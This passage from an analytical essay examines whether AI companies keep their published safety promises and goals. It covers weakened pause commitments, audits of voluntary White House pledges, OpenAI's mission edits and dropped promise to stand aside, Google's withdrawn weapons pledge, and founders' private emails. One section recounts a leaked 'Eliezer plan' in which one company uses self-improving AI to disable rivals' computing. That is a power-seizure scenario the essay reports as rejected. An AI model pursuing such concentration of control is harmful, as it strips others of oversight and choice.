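The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. It also had to assume that official company reports were truthful. Still, it published the evidence it gave to the reviewers, so readers who distrust the grades can check it themselves.

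An endorsement doesn't guarantee a plan, either. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the chief executive of Z.ai signed the institute's statement. Seven months later, the reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety, and the institute described the company's deference to government guidance as "complete passivity".

### Four promises to pause

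The most useful evidence in the Index is its record of how four companies changed their promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. The wording of those promises matters more here than the companies' grades, and anyone can compare the documents.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures | It would delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
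| OpenAI | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | It would "halt further development" at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but "may adjust its requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold further deployment or development"; later, its plan "may involve" doing so | No commitment to pause |
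| Meta | "Stop" at the critical level and "Do not release" at the high level | "Develop with mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

Google DeepMind's change is the easiest to interpret, because the company first changed "would" to "may" and then removed the promise. In April 2026, only nine months after the previous version of its framework, Meta replaced its instruction to stop.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Its earlier sentence is about deploying models and its later one is mainly about developing them, so they aren't two versions of the same promise. The exception for rivals is a clearer sign of weakening, but OpenAI says it would use the exception only if doing so didn't increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

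Anthropic argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that imposing strong safeguards on itself regardless of what its competitors did could be counterproductive. This is a serious argument, because the world might be no safer if Anthropic stopped and a less careful company took its place. But if three developers were all within two months of one another, none would have a significant lead, so under Anthropic's wording none would have to delay, even though a delay might be most valuable in a close race. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

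The same policy made Anthropic easier to check in other ways. The company promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to have an outside reviewer assess, about once a year, whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous. However, the annual review covers only procedure, so Anthropic could follow every step and pass even if it released a dangerous model.

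In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, claims that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The documents don't go that far. Meta still requires safeguards, and OpenAI's exception has the limits described above. Constantin and Faisal reported that since the Index came out, OpenAI has paused work on its strongest models and Anthropic has delayed training its next generation. Companies can still stop under the weaker wording, but outsiders have weaker grounds for objecting when a company continues.

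Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development. As the Future of Life Institute points out, they would slow or pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither promised to go first, and their proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

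An auditor who compared each company only with its latest framework would have missed all these changes. A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before having to act on it. Auditors therefore need the old versions and should treat a weakened promise as a finding in itself.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether they had kept them, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator was whether a company had a program for detecting insiders who might steal its models. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

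On average, the companies earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple did worst with 13 percent, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff. The companies did especially poorly on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because they count Palantir as meeting none of the requirements in the first figure and all of them in the second. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes the public will help choose an end-state.

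The study's main weakness is that it measures disclosure. A company may protect its models well and have good reason not to explain how. It may also publish an impressive account of something it would have done even if it had promised nothing. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces because customers want that information.

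The scoring was also difficult. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or 76 percent, before the whole team settled the rest. That is well above chance, since they would have agreed on about half if each had awarded points at random 53 percent of the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

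Vague promises can also be easier to satisfy. Wang and colleagues credited at least ten companies with protecting children, but at most two with having a program to detect insider threats. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with organizations that fight child exploitation, even though encryption on its platforms makes that exploitation harder to detect. If Merrow promised only that power would be "broadly shared", it could earn a point by giving schools free access to a chatbot. A company can therefore score highly without doing much if its promises require little.

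Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 74 percent on average, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Membership may have helped, because the forum publishes guidance on safety practices, but the members also include the largest AI developers, which have more staff to do safety work and write about it. Early signers also scored higher than later ones, and larger staffs could explain that difference too.

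Others have since tried to track such promises. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman ran one website that tracked companies' safety practices and another that examined their safety claims, but last updated both in September 2025. Anthropic has a page that matches its voluntary commitments to its actions. This saves auditors a lot of searching, but Anthropic decides what counts as fulfillment. If Merrow publishes a twenty-year aim, it shouldn't assume that a volunteer will still be checking it in 2045.

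### When climate targets came due

Corporate climate targets offer a better test of what happens when a promise comes due, because they often include a number and a date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. It used the companies' own disclosures to classify each target as met, failed or disappeared. A target counted as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it without giving an outcome.

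| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

Among companies that reported an outcome, 88 percent met their targets. If all the companies that stopped reporting had failed, the overall success rate would be 61 percent. The true rate is probably in between, since a company can abandon a target because it was going badly or because it adopted a better one.

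Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of the missed target for only three of the 88 companies that reported missing theirs. They also found no significant reaction in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet announcing the targets had earned companies better coverage and environmental ratings.

This seriously weakens the idea that publicity alone makes a promise binding. In the earlier example, Merrow kept a specific promise because people had a 90 percent chance of recognizing a breach. If the chance were three in 88, the expected loss from a breach would fall from 135 to about 5, and Merrow would break the promise for almost any gain. Investors and rating organizations didn't react, which suggests that they, like the media, weren't paying much attention.

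The study relied on companies' own reports of their results, and in 2020 the pandemic cut travel and production, which probably helped some of them meet their targets. The researchers could also have missed a small penalty for failure, since they had only 88 acknowledged failures to examine. More people would probably notice if a leading AI developer abandoned its end-state than if a packaging company missed an emissions target. But they might notice a dramatic reversal and still miss a developer that simply stopped publishing its figures on computing power.

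### A promise to everyone

In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a business association, promising to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. Many people took it as a break with the view that companies exist mainly for their shareholders. The statement contained no dates or measures, and no guidance on what a company should do when those groups' interests conflicted.

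For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies that signed the statement who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board of directors had. Boards normally approve major changes in a company's purpose, so the chief executives probably didn't expect the statement to change much. But the companies that answered may differ from the many that didn't.

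In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined the governance documents of more than a hundred public companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement, which committed them to delivering value to all stakeholders. Most kept guidelines that put shareholders first, and most didn't mention the statement in the documents they sent to shareholders before annual meetings. When shareholders proposed that companies put the statement into practice, the companies generally replied that it didn't require them to change anything.

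This evidence is about documents, and a company could raise wages or treat suppliers better without amending its guidelines. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2024) looks at conduct more directly. Signatories had promised to look after communities and workers, but they violated environmental and labor rules more often and paid more in penalties than other companies in their industries. This comparison doesn't show whether signing the statement changed how companies behaved, and regulators may watch large, well-known companies more closely.

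The signatories can reply that they were already serving everyone and had promised only to continue. Nobody can refute this from the statement, because it set no standard for how well a company had to treat its workers. Merrow's vague draft would leave an auditor with the same problem.

### Missions and advertised values

Mission statements are even harder to audit, and researchers have mostly asked whether they help organizations perform well. Sebastian Desmidt, Anita Prinzie and Adelien Decramer combined two decades of such studies in *Looking for the Value of Mission Statements* (2011) and found a small positive relationship between mission statements and financial performance.

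This does not show that missions cause success, because well-run companies may be more likely to write them. It also shows little about whether companies pursue their missions. Merrow could become very profitable by abandoning its promise to benefit all people, and a study of financial performance would count that as a success.

For *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales read the websites of S&P 500 companies and found that 85 percent had a section on corporate culture. Most advertised values such as innovation, integrity and respect, but the advertised values had no apparent connection with how well the companies performed.

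They then used employee surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which asked, among other things, whether managers' actions matched their words and whether managers were honest and ethical. Companies whose employees rated their managers' integrity highly did perform better. Integrity may help a company succeed, but success may also lead employees to rate their managers more generously. The companies had also chosen to take part in the surveys, so they probably weren't typical.

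AI auditors could borrow this method. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documents may undervalue a company's safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. An independent organization could survey Merrow's employees anonymously each year on whether the company's actions matched its end-state statement. Employees would know about canceled projects and ignored warnings that never appear in public reports. Fear or share ownership would bias some answers, but a sharp drop in positive answers would still be a useful warning.

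### Dates, measures and outside checks

Dates and measures clearly make promises easier to audit. Jiang and colleagues could classify 721 climate targets as met or failed, whereas researchers still argue about what the Business Roundtable's signatories promised. It's less clear that adding dates and measures to promises makes companies more likely to keep them, because companies choose which promises to make precise.

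Suppose 100 companies are confident of cutting their emissions and 90 of them will succeed, while another 100 are doubtful and 40 will succeed. Eighty of the confident companies and 20 of the doubtful ones set a dated target. Even if the targets change no company's behavior, 80 of the 100 companies with targets will succeed (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4), compared with 50 of the 100 without them. An auditor who ignored that confident companies were more likely to set targets would wrongly conclude that setting a date raised the success rate by 30 percentage points.

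The experiments on goals avoided this problem by assigning goals at random, and they give some reason to think precision helps, at least with short tasks. But a company may be tempted to change a precise promise that becomes very inconvenient, as the four AI developers did.

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable. For example, a company could publish a report on what it had done to meet a commitment six months after making it. These recommendations are sensible, but the study didn't test them, since all sixteen companies made essentially the same commitments. The researchers recommend verification mainly because they had so much trouble finding out what the companies had done.

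The climate targets suggest two additions. Merrow should set a date on which it will publish the outcome even if it has since dropped the promise, so that it can't abandon a target unnoticed. It should also name somebody who will read the result and has a reason to react, such as a legislative committee or a large customer whose contract depends on it. Otherwise Merrow could truthfully report that it had exceeded its one-fifth limit and face no consequences.

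Companies that expect to pass an audit are more willing to invite one, which makes it hard to tell whether audits change what companies do. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. If reluctant companies are audited as well as willing ones, researchers will have a better chance of measuring the effect of audits.

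## Case histories of AI goals changed or kept private

Case histories give a closer view of how people inside an organization came to drop a promise and whether publishing it made any difference. Audits can count how many promises companies kept, but they rarely show either of these things. OpenAI and Google changed goals they had published. OpenAI's leaders also argued in private about who should control AGI, and the safety nonprofit MIRI kept its research secret but told the public what the research was for.

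### OpenAI's mission line

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit must describe its mission every year in a public tax return. The Internal Revenue Service can use the description to judge whether the organization still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Change in the mission line |
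|---|---|
| 2016 | Original text: advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing a financial return; help the world build safe AI; openly share plans and capabilities |
| 2018 | Drops building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaces "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself instead of helping the world build it |
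| 2022 | Adds that the AI should benefit humanity "safely" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Keeps one sentence, about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity"; drops safety and financial return |

The 2018 edit to OpenAI's tax return is the most relevant to end-states, because it removed the only sentence in which the company had said it wanted to share its plans. Until then, people could have cited that sentence when asking OpenAI what world it was working toward.

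When OpenAI dropped "safely" in 2024, it removed the mention of safety from its tax return, but the edit is weak evidence that its aims changed that year. OpenAI had added the word only two years earlier, though it had mentioned safe AI since 2016. The sentence it adopted instead had stood near the top of its charter since 2018. The charter follows that sentence with a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", but the tax return does not.

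A stated goal can also mislead if its wording stays the same while the organization changes. OpenAI set up a company with profit-seeking investors in 2019, yet the nonprofit's tax returns continued to describe a goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" through 2023. The nonprofit could say that the phrase was still true of itself, but few people donating to OpenAI or taking a job there would have drawn that distinction.

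All these edits were public, but someone who read only the latest return would not have noticed that anything was missing. Willison made the edits easy to see by loading the versions into software that programmers use to track changes in code.

### The promise to stand aside

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to help, rather than compete with, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

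In January 2018 Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk, then a co-chair of OpenAI, that it should take a "better red than dead" view and refuse to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". The private email, published in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), suggests that at least one founder sincerely held this view. Brockman also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", so he knew the stance would help the organization.

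Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI that same month, presented the charter as the document that governed how the organization approached its mission. OpenAI later wrote the charter into its operating agreement. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes a clause that gives the mission and the charter's principles precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

In March 2026 the argument surfaced that the condition had been met and that OpenAI should now stand aside. The argument depends on AGI being near, on another developer being about to reach it before OpenAI, and on that developer being careful. Altman had supported the first claim himself. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic was the obvious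 candidate for the careful rival, since former OpenAI employees had founded it with an emphasis on safety and its models were competing with OpenAI's for the lead.

OpenAI could argue in several ways that its promise did not apply. In March 2026 the end of the president's term was 34 months away, while the charter mentions 24 months. OpenAI had also kept for itself the decision about which projects counted as value-aligned. "Success" could mean either building AGI at all or building it first. If three laboratories each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, all three pass the test under the first meaning. Under the second, their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent, so at most one laboratory can pass. In a close race none would, and the promise would not take effect in the kind of race that led OpenAI to make it.

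OpenAI did not stand aside, and on April 26, 2026, it published new principles that left out its promise to do so (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). OpenAI now expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. After such a joint pause, OpenAI could resume competing, whereas the charter had promised to help someone else finish first. Despite pledging transparency about such changes, Altman did not mention the old promise or explain why he had left it out.

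The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. That month the company released *OpenAI public policy agenda* (2026), which names the five new principles as the guide to its work. An employee checking whether the promise still held would have found it in the charter but not in the newer document. OpenAI could say that it had never withdrawn the promise, while its critics could say that it had plainly stopped relying on it. OpenAI had neither broken nor rewritten the promise, so auditors who look for those changes might miss this case.

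### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under their agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would also end once OpenAI achieved AGI. This partly settled who would hold power after AGI, and was more specific than the mission line, because it kept the most capable systems from one large investor.

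OpenAI's public charter defines AGI by the work it can do better than people. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a different test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

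AI could easily meet one test without meeting the other. AI that did nearly all office work might never earn $100 billion if competition made it cheap, while a much less capable chatbot might earn that much from subscriptions and advertising. People who relied on the charter to judge when Microsoft would lose its rights therefore had the wrong definition, and they couldn't have known it until the press reported the terms.

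In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was a clear improvement on letting one of the parties decide, but it lasted only six months. On April 27, 2026, the day after the new principles appeared, OpenAI announced that Microsoft's license would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that wording that the clause no longer applied.

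This clause took something away from Microsoft, so Microsoft had every reason to want it gone. The company's financial stake and lawyers, which might make a contract seem a better safeguard than a charter, therefore didn't help protect the clause. The public had the most to gain from it but took no part in the negotiations. If Merrow wanted to protect its one-fifth limit by contract, it should sign with someone who would lose if the limit disappeared.

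### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed four things the company would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

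The list was far from an end-state statement, but it excluded things that customers wanted to buy, and it seems to have affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so the principles may have been a respectable reason for leaving a contest that Google expected to lose.

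Employees still appealed to Google's AI principles. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter, later reported by *Time*, arguing that the company's contracts with militaries went against those principles. As the argument from resistance to capture predicts, they could all point to the same sentence, but they had no power to enforce it. A few weeks earlier, Google had fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

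On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of prohibitions. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the decision in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the prohibitions with a promise to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks, and to use human oversight in keeping with international law and human rights.

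Someone who thinks democracies need strong armies could reasonably see the 2018 pledge as a mistake and openly reversing it as the right correction. But Hassabis and Manyika argued for helping democratic governments with their security, which doesn't by itself explain why Google also dropped its limit on surveillance. The replacement is also much harder to check, because people can disagree about whether benefits "substantially" outweigh risks, whereas finding a Google weapon would have shown that the company had broken its old pledge.

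The press reported the change within hours. Amnesty International condemned it, and Human Rights Watch said it showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. The Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google had consulted neither its employees nor the public. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly 7 percent of its market value the next day, but it had also just reported disappointing cloud revenue and very high spending plans, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors felt about weapons. Nothing on the scale of the 2018 revolt followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

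### What OpenAI's founders told one another

On June 24, 2015, about six months before OpenAI was publicly announced, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for it. The email appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong compilation of emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and from OpenAI's own blog. Altman wanted to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

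This was only an early proposal, and OpenAI never had that board. But it shows how little readers can learn from a mission statement. OpenAI could have put "for the good of the world" in any of its tax returns, and nobody could have guessed from the phrase that the founders had considered letting five wealthy Americans decide the hard cases. If Altman had published the plan, someone would have immediately asked how it would distribute power when five people kept the final say.

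The emails also discuss the promise of openness. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone wrote to Musk that giving away AI research might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told his colleagues that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup". OpenAI said in its 2016 tax return that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly.

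OpenAI hid only part of this view. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at *Wired*, saying that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI likewise warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. The public could therefore have learned that OpenAI's openness had limits, but not that it was partly meant to attract staff.

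By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars. Brockman outlined three stages to Musk: a research nonprofit until the end of that year, then a for-profit company, then a "Government project (when: ??)". Neither OpenAI's mission statement nor its charter mentions a government project, though many recruits would have wanted to know they might end up working on one.

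The negotiations about the for-profit company then broke down over control, a dispute that ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* treats as central to the later lawsuit. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly and leave him with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever objected that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but they feared that he would keep it once AGI came within reach, "despite current intent to the contrary". Patell and Guest later described the same worry about countries.

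In the same letter, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that the prospect of money had been driving their own decisions, and that they hadn't thought seriously about what success would mean for the world because it had seemed "so hubristic". Musk ended the talks that afternoon and left the board five months later.

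People who had spent almost two years working together to build AGI didn't know what the others wanted it for. Writing down an end-state, even for themselves, would have forced them to discuss this earlier. Yet secrecy didn't stop Brockman and Sutskever from reminding Musk that the goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and refusing his terms. Private candor worked because they had the standing to refuse, whereas a junior engineer with the same misgivings would have had less bargaining power.

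Part of this argument reached the public seven months later, when OpenAI promised in its charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Readers could not have known that OpenAI had just faced this danger among its own leaders. The emails became public only because Musk sued. Most came out in 2024, about seven years after he and his co-founders wrote them. By then OpenAI was one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

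The record is also selective. OpenAI chose many of the emails to defend itself against Musk, and both sides chose exhibits for the 2026 trial. A more complete record might favor someone else. The Verge reported in its summary of the exhibits that Musk had largely drafted OpenAI's mission and had stressed the importance of a nonprofit. Readers would be unlikely to guess this from a blog post about how much control he demanded.

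### Altman's three endgames

In mid-October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three possible outcomes for AI. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* made the talk public within days. Long Yue's *Altman提出AI发展的三条"终局之路"*, a detailed summary in Chinese, attributes the account to two people with knowledge of the talk.

One possibility was an international inspectorate, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would enforce safety standards on the most advanced developers. Another was for the leading laboratories to merge, or to work through a joint institution that would supply models to the participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", because about ten years earlier Hassabis had proposed an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the remaining scenario, which he named the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI,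 one company builds AI that can improve itself, then uses the resulting wealth to cut everyone else off from computing power and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

Altman preferred the inspectorate. He said of the outcome in which one company disables its rivals, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). Long reports that Altman had included it only for completeness. Altman also told employees that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote.

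Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026), a Chinese analysis, points out that the talk was not official strategy and that OpenAI's leaders had publicly proposed a similar inspectorate in May 2023. The leak therefore did not expose a secret end-state, but it did reveal a new deadline and Altman's account of the obstacles. He said that an inspectorate and a merger would both require large-scale coordination by companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not let its competitors gain ground in the meantime. Anyone could see that the April principles left out the charter's promise to stand aside, but this remark to employees is the closest thing on record to an explanation for the omission.

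Publication might also have improved the discussion. Huxiu notes that in 2022 Yudkowsky used burning all GPUs to illustrate how drastic an act might have to be to stop others from building dangerous AI, and said he wasn't proposing it. Hassabis's own July 2026 proposal is much more modest than a merger. He suggested a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and companies would at first submit models to it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the text had been public, both men could have corrected it. Instead, OpenAI's employees heard two colorful labels in private, and some took the "Eliezer plan" as a veiled criticism of Anthropic.

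Privacy has some value here, though, because leaders need to be able to discuss terrible options in order to reject them. Much of the coverage led with melted GPUs rather than the inspectorate that Altman favored, and an executive who expects every meeting to become a headline will stop comparing end-states with employees at all. That is a good reason to keep early discussions private, but it becomes a poor one as the deadline approaches, because by then OpenAI would be choosing which arrangement of world power to promote, and the people who would live under it would have heard of the choice only by accident.

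Altman seems to recognize part of the problem. In an October 29 interview, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), he said that his field had not done "a great job of explaining to people" why AI's potential downsides are worth it. A month later OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence, and Constantin found that it did not provide for an inspector. Altman had been more specific about institutions with his employees than OpenAI was with the public.

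Leaks are a poor substitute for publication because the person who leaks has to take a risk. According to Long, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety for improperly sharing information with outside organizations, and this led some of their colleagues to question the company's commitment to safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give other employees a reason to keep quiet.

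### Secret research with a public purpose

In November 2018 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He worried that ideas for making AI safe might also help people build more powerful AI. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to keep asking whether each new idea was safe to share. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for outsiders to evaluate the work.

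MIRI was much more open about its aims. It had explained in a late 2017 fundraising appeal that it hoped somebody would develop a limited, reliable AGI and use it to end the period in which anyone could build a catastrophic one. Readers could object to that plan without seeing any of MIRI's theorems, as Critch later objected to plans for a "pivotal act". OpenAI did almost the opposite in 2017, publishing most of its research while its founders argued in private about who would control the result.

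Secrecy about research also caused problems. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the main work it had begun in 2017 had not gone well enough and that it was looking for new approaches. Other researchers couldn't tell whether the ideas were bad or just unfinished, and couldn't learn from the failure. The policy may also have kept dangerous ideas from spreading, but outsiders can't measure that, and MIRI could only guess what others would have done with its results.

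The institute then changed its strategy. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive to warnings than it expected. Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to general readers in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

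MIRI had little choice about becoming more public when it shifted from technical research, much of which can be done in private, to seeking a government ban, which requires telling people what it wants and why. Its openness therefore isn't strong evidence of unusual virtue. But MIRI did announce that it had changed its plan and explained why, which allowed donors who preferred the old plan to leave. OpenAI made no such announcement about its promise to stand aside.

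### What publication changed

| Goal or discussion | How long it lasted | How outsiders learned of the change or secret | Visible effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wish to share plans openly | About two years | By comparing tax returns | None |
| OpenAI's promise to stand aside | Eight years before the new principles left it out | By comparing the charter with the principles | None; OpenAI never acted on it |
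| Microsoft's loss of rights at AGI | Nearly seven years | Company announcements and a press report | OpenAI had to renegotiate with Microsoft |
| Google's weapons and surveillance pledges | More than six and a half years | Google's announcement | Google cited its principles when it left a large contract competition |
| The OpenAI founders' dispute over control | About seven years in private | A lawsuit | Two founders blocked Musk's terms |
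| Altman's comparison of endgames | Days in private | A leak | Too early to tell |
| MIRI's research | Private by default from 2018 | MIRI announced the policy itself | Outsiders couldn't evaluate the work |

Publishing a goal did the most to make changes to it visible. People could compare the old and new wording of OpenAI's mission and Google's principles without a lawsuit or a leak, and in Google's case they did so within hours. The OpenAI founders' emails became public only after seven years and a court case.

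There is much less evidence that publishing slowed anyone down. The best candidate is Google's pledge, which had advantages over OpenAI's promise to stand aside. The pledge named particular products, so it could apply to a proposed contract at any time. Employees had also fought for it, and if Snyder and Borghard's findings carry over, that made them more likely to defend it. Almost nobody outside OpenAI had campaigned for its promise, which would have applied only once, near the end of the race, on terms that OpenAI would interpret.

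Google and OpenAI both received bad press for changing course but kept winning customers, so the consequences were small. OpenAI drew slightly less criticism because it left its old charter in place, and no longer mentioning a promise is less newsworthy than dropping a ban on weapons, as Google did. A company that learned from these two examples would replace its principles quietly and leave the old ones published.

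These histories can't show how often organizations keep their published goals, because each case is known for a change, a leak or a lawsuit. If eighteen of twenty organizations had kept their published goals, the case histories would still come from the other two. Private aims that nobody leaked are missing. The cases also aren't independent, since Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Yudkowsky appear in one another's stories, and all the organizations are based in the United States or have American owners. None of them had published a full end-state statement, so the histories show only what happened to parts of one. Competition in AI also became much fiercer between 2018 and 2025. Google's pledge may have delayed the point at which that competition pushed it into military work, or it may have had no effect on the timing.

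The JEDI contract offers a rough comparison on that last point. Microsoft and Amazon had made no pledge like Google's, and both stayed in the competition after Google left. Some Microsoft employees published a letter asking the company to withdraw, but they had no company pledge to quote. Microsoft bid anyway and won in 2019, although the Pentagon canceled the contract two years later. Google's missing certifications undermine the comparison, since it might have withdrawn even without its pledge.

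## Whether courts and regulators can enforce a stated goal

The employees who quoted Google's weapons pledge couldn't make the company keep it, but a court can sometimes enforce a promise. In the United States, who may sue to enforce one depends largely on the developer's legal form.

| Legal position | Who can act | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | State attorneys general; sometimes directors or donors | The charity used its assets for something outside its purpose |
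| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors failed to balance the public purpose against other interests |
| Listed company | Investors; the Securities and Exchange Commission | The company misled investors about something that mattered to them |
| Seller to consumers | The Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general; in some states, customers | The company was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affected their choice |

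A developer can be in several of these positions at once. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation that sells to consumers, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, sells to consumers and has been publicly listed since November 2026. None of these positions lets ordinary members of the public sue over the kind of world a developer is trying to build.

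### Musk's case against OpenAI

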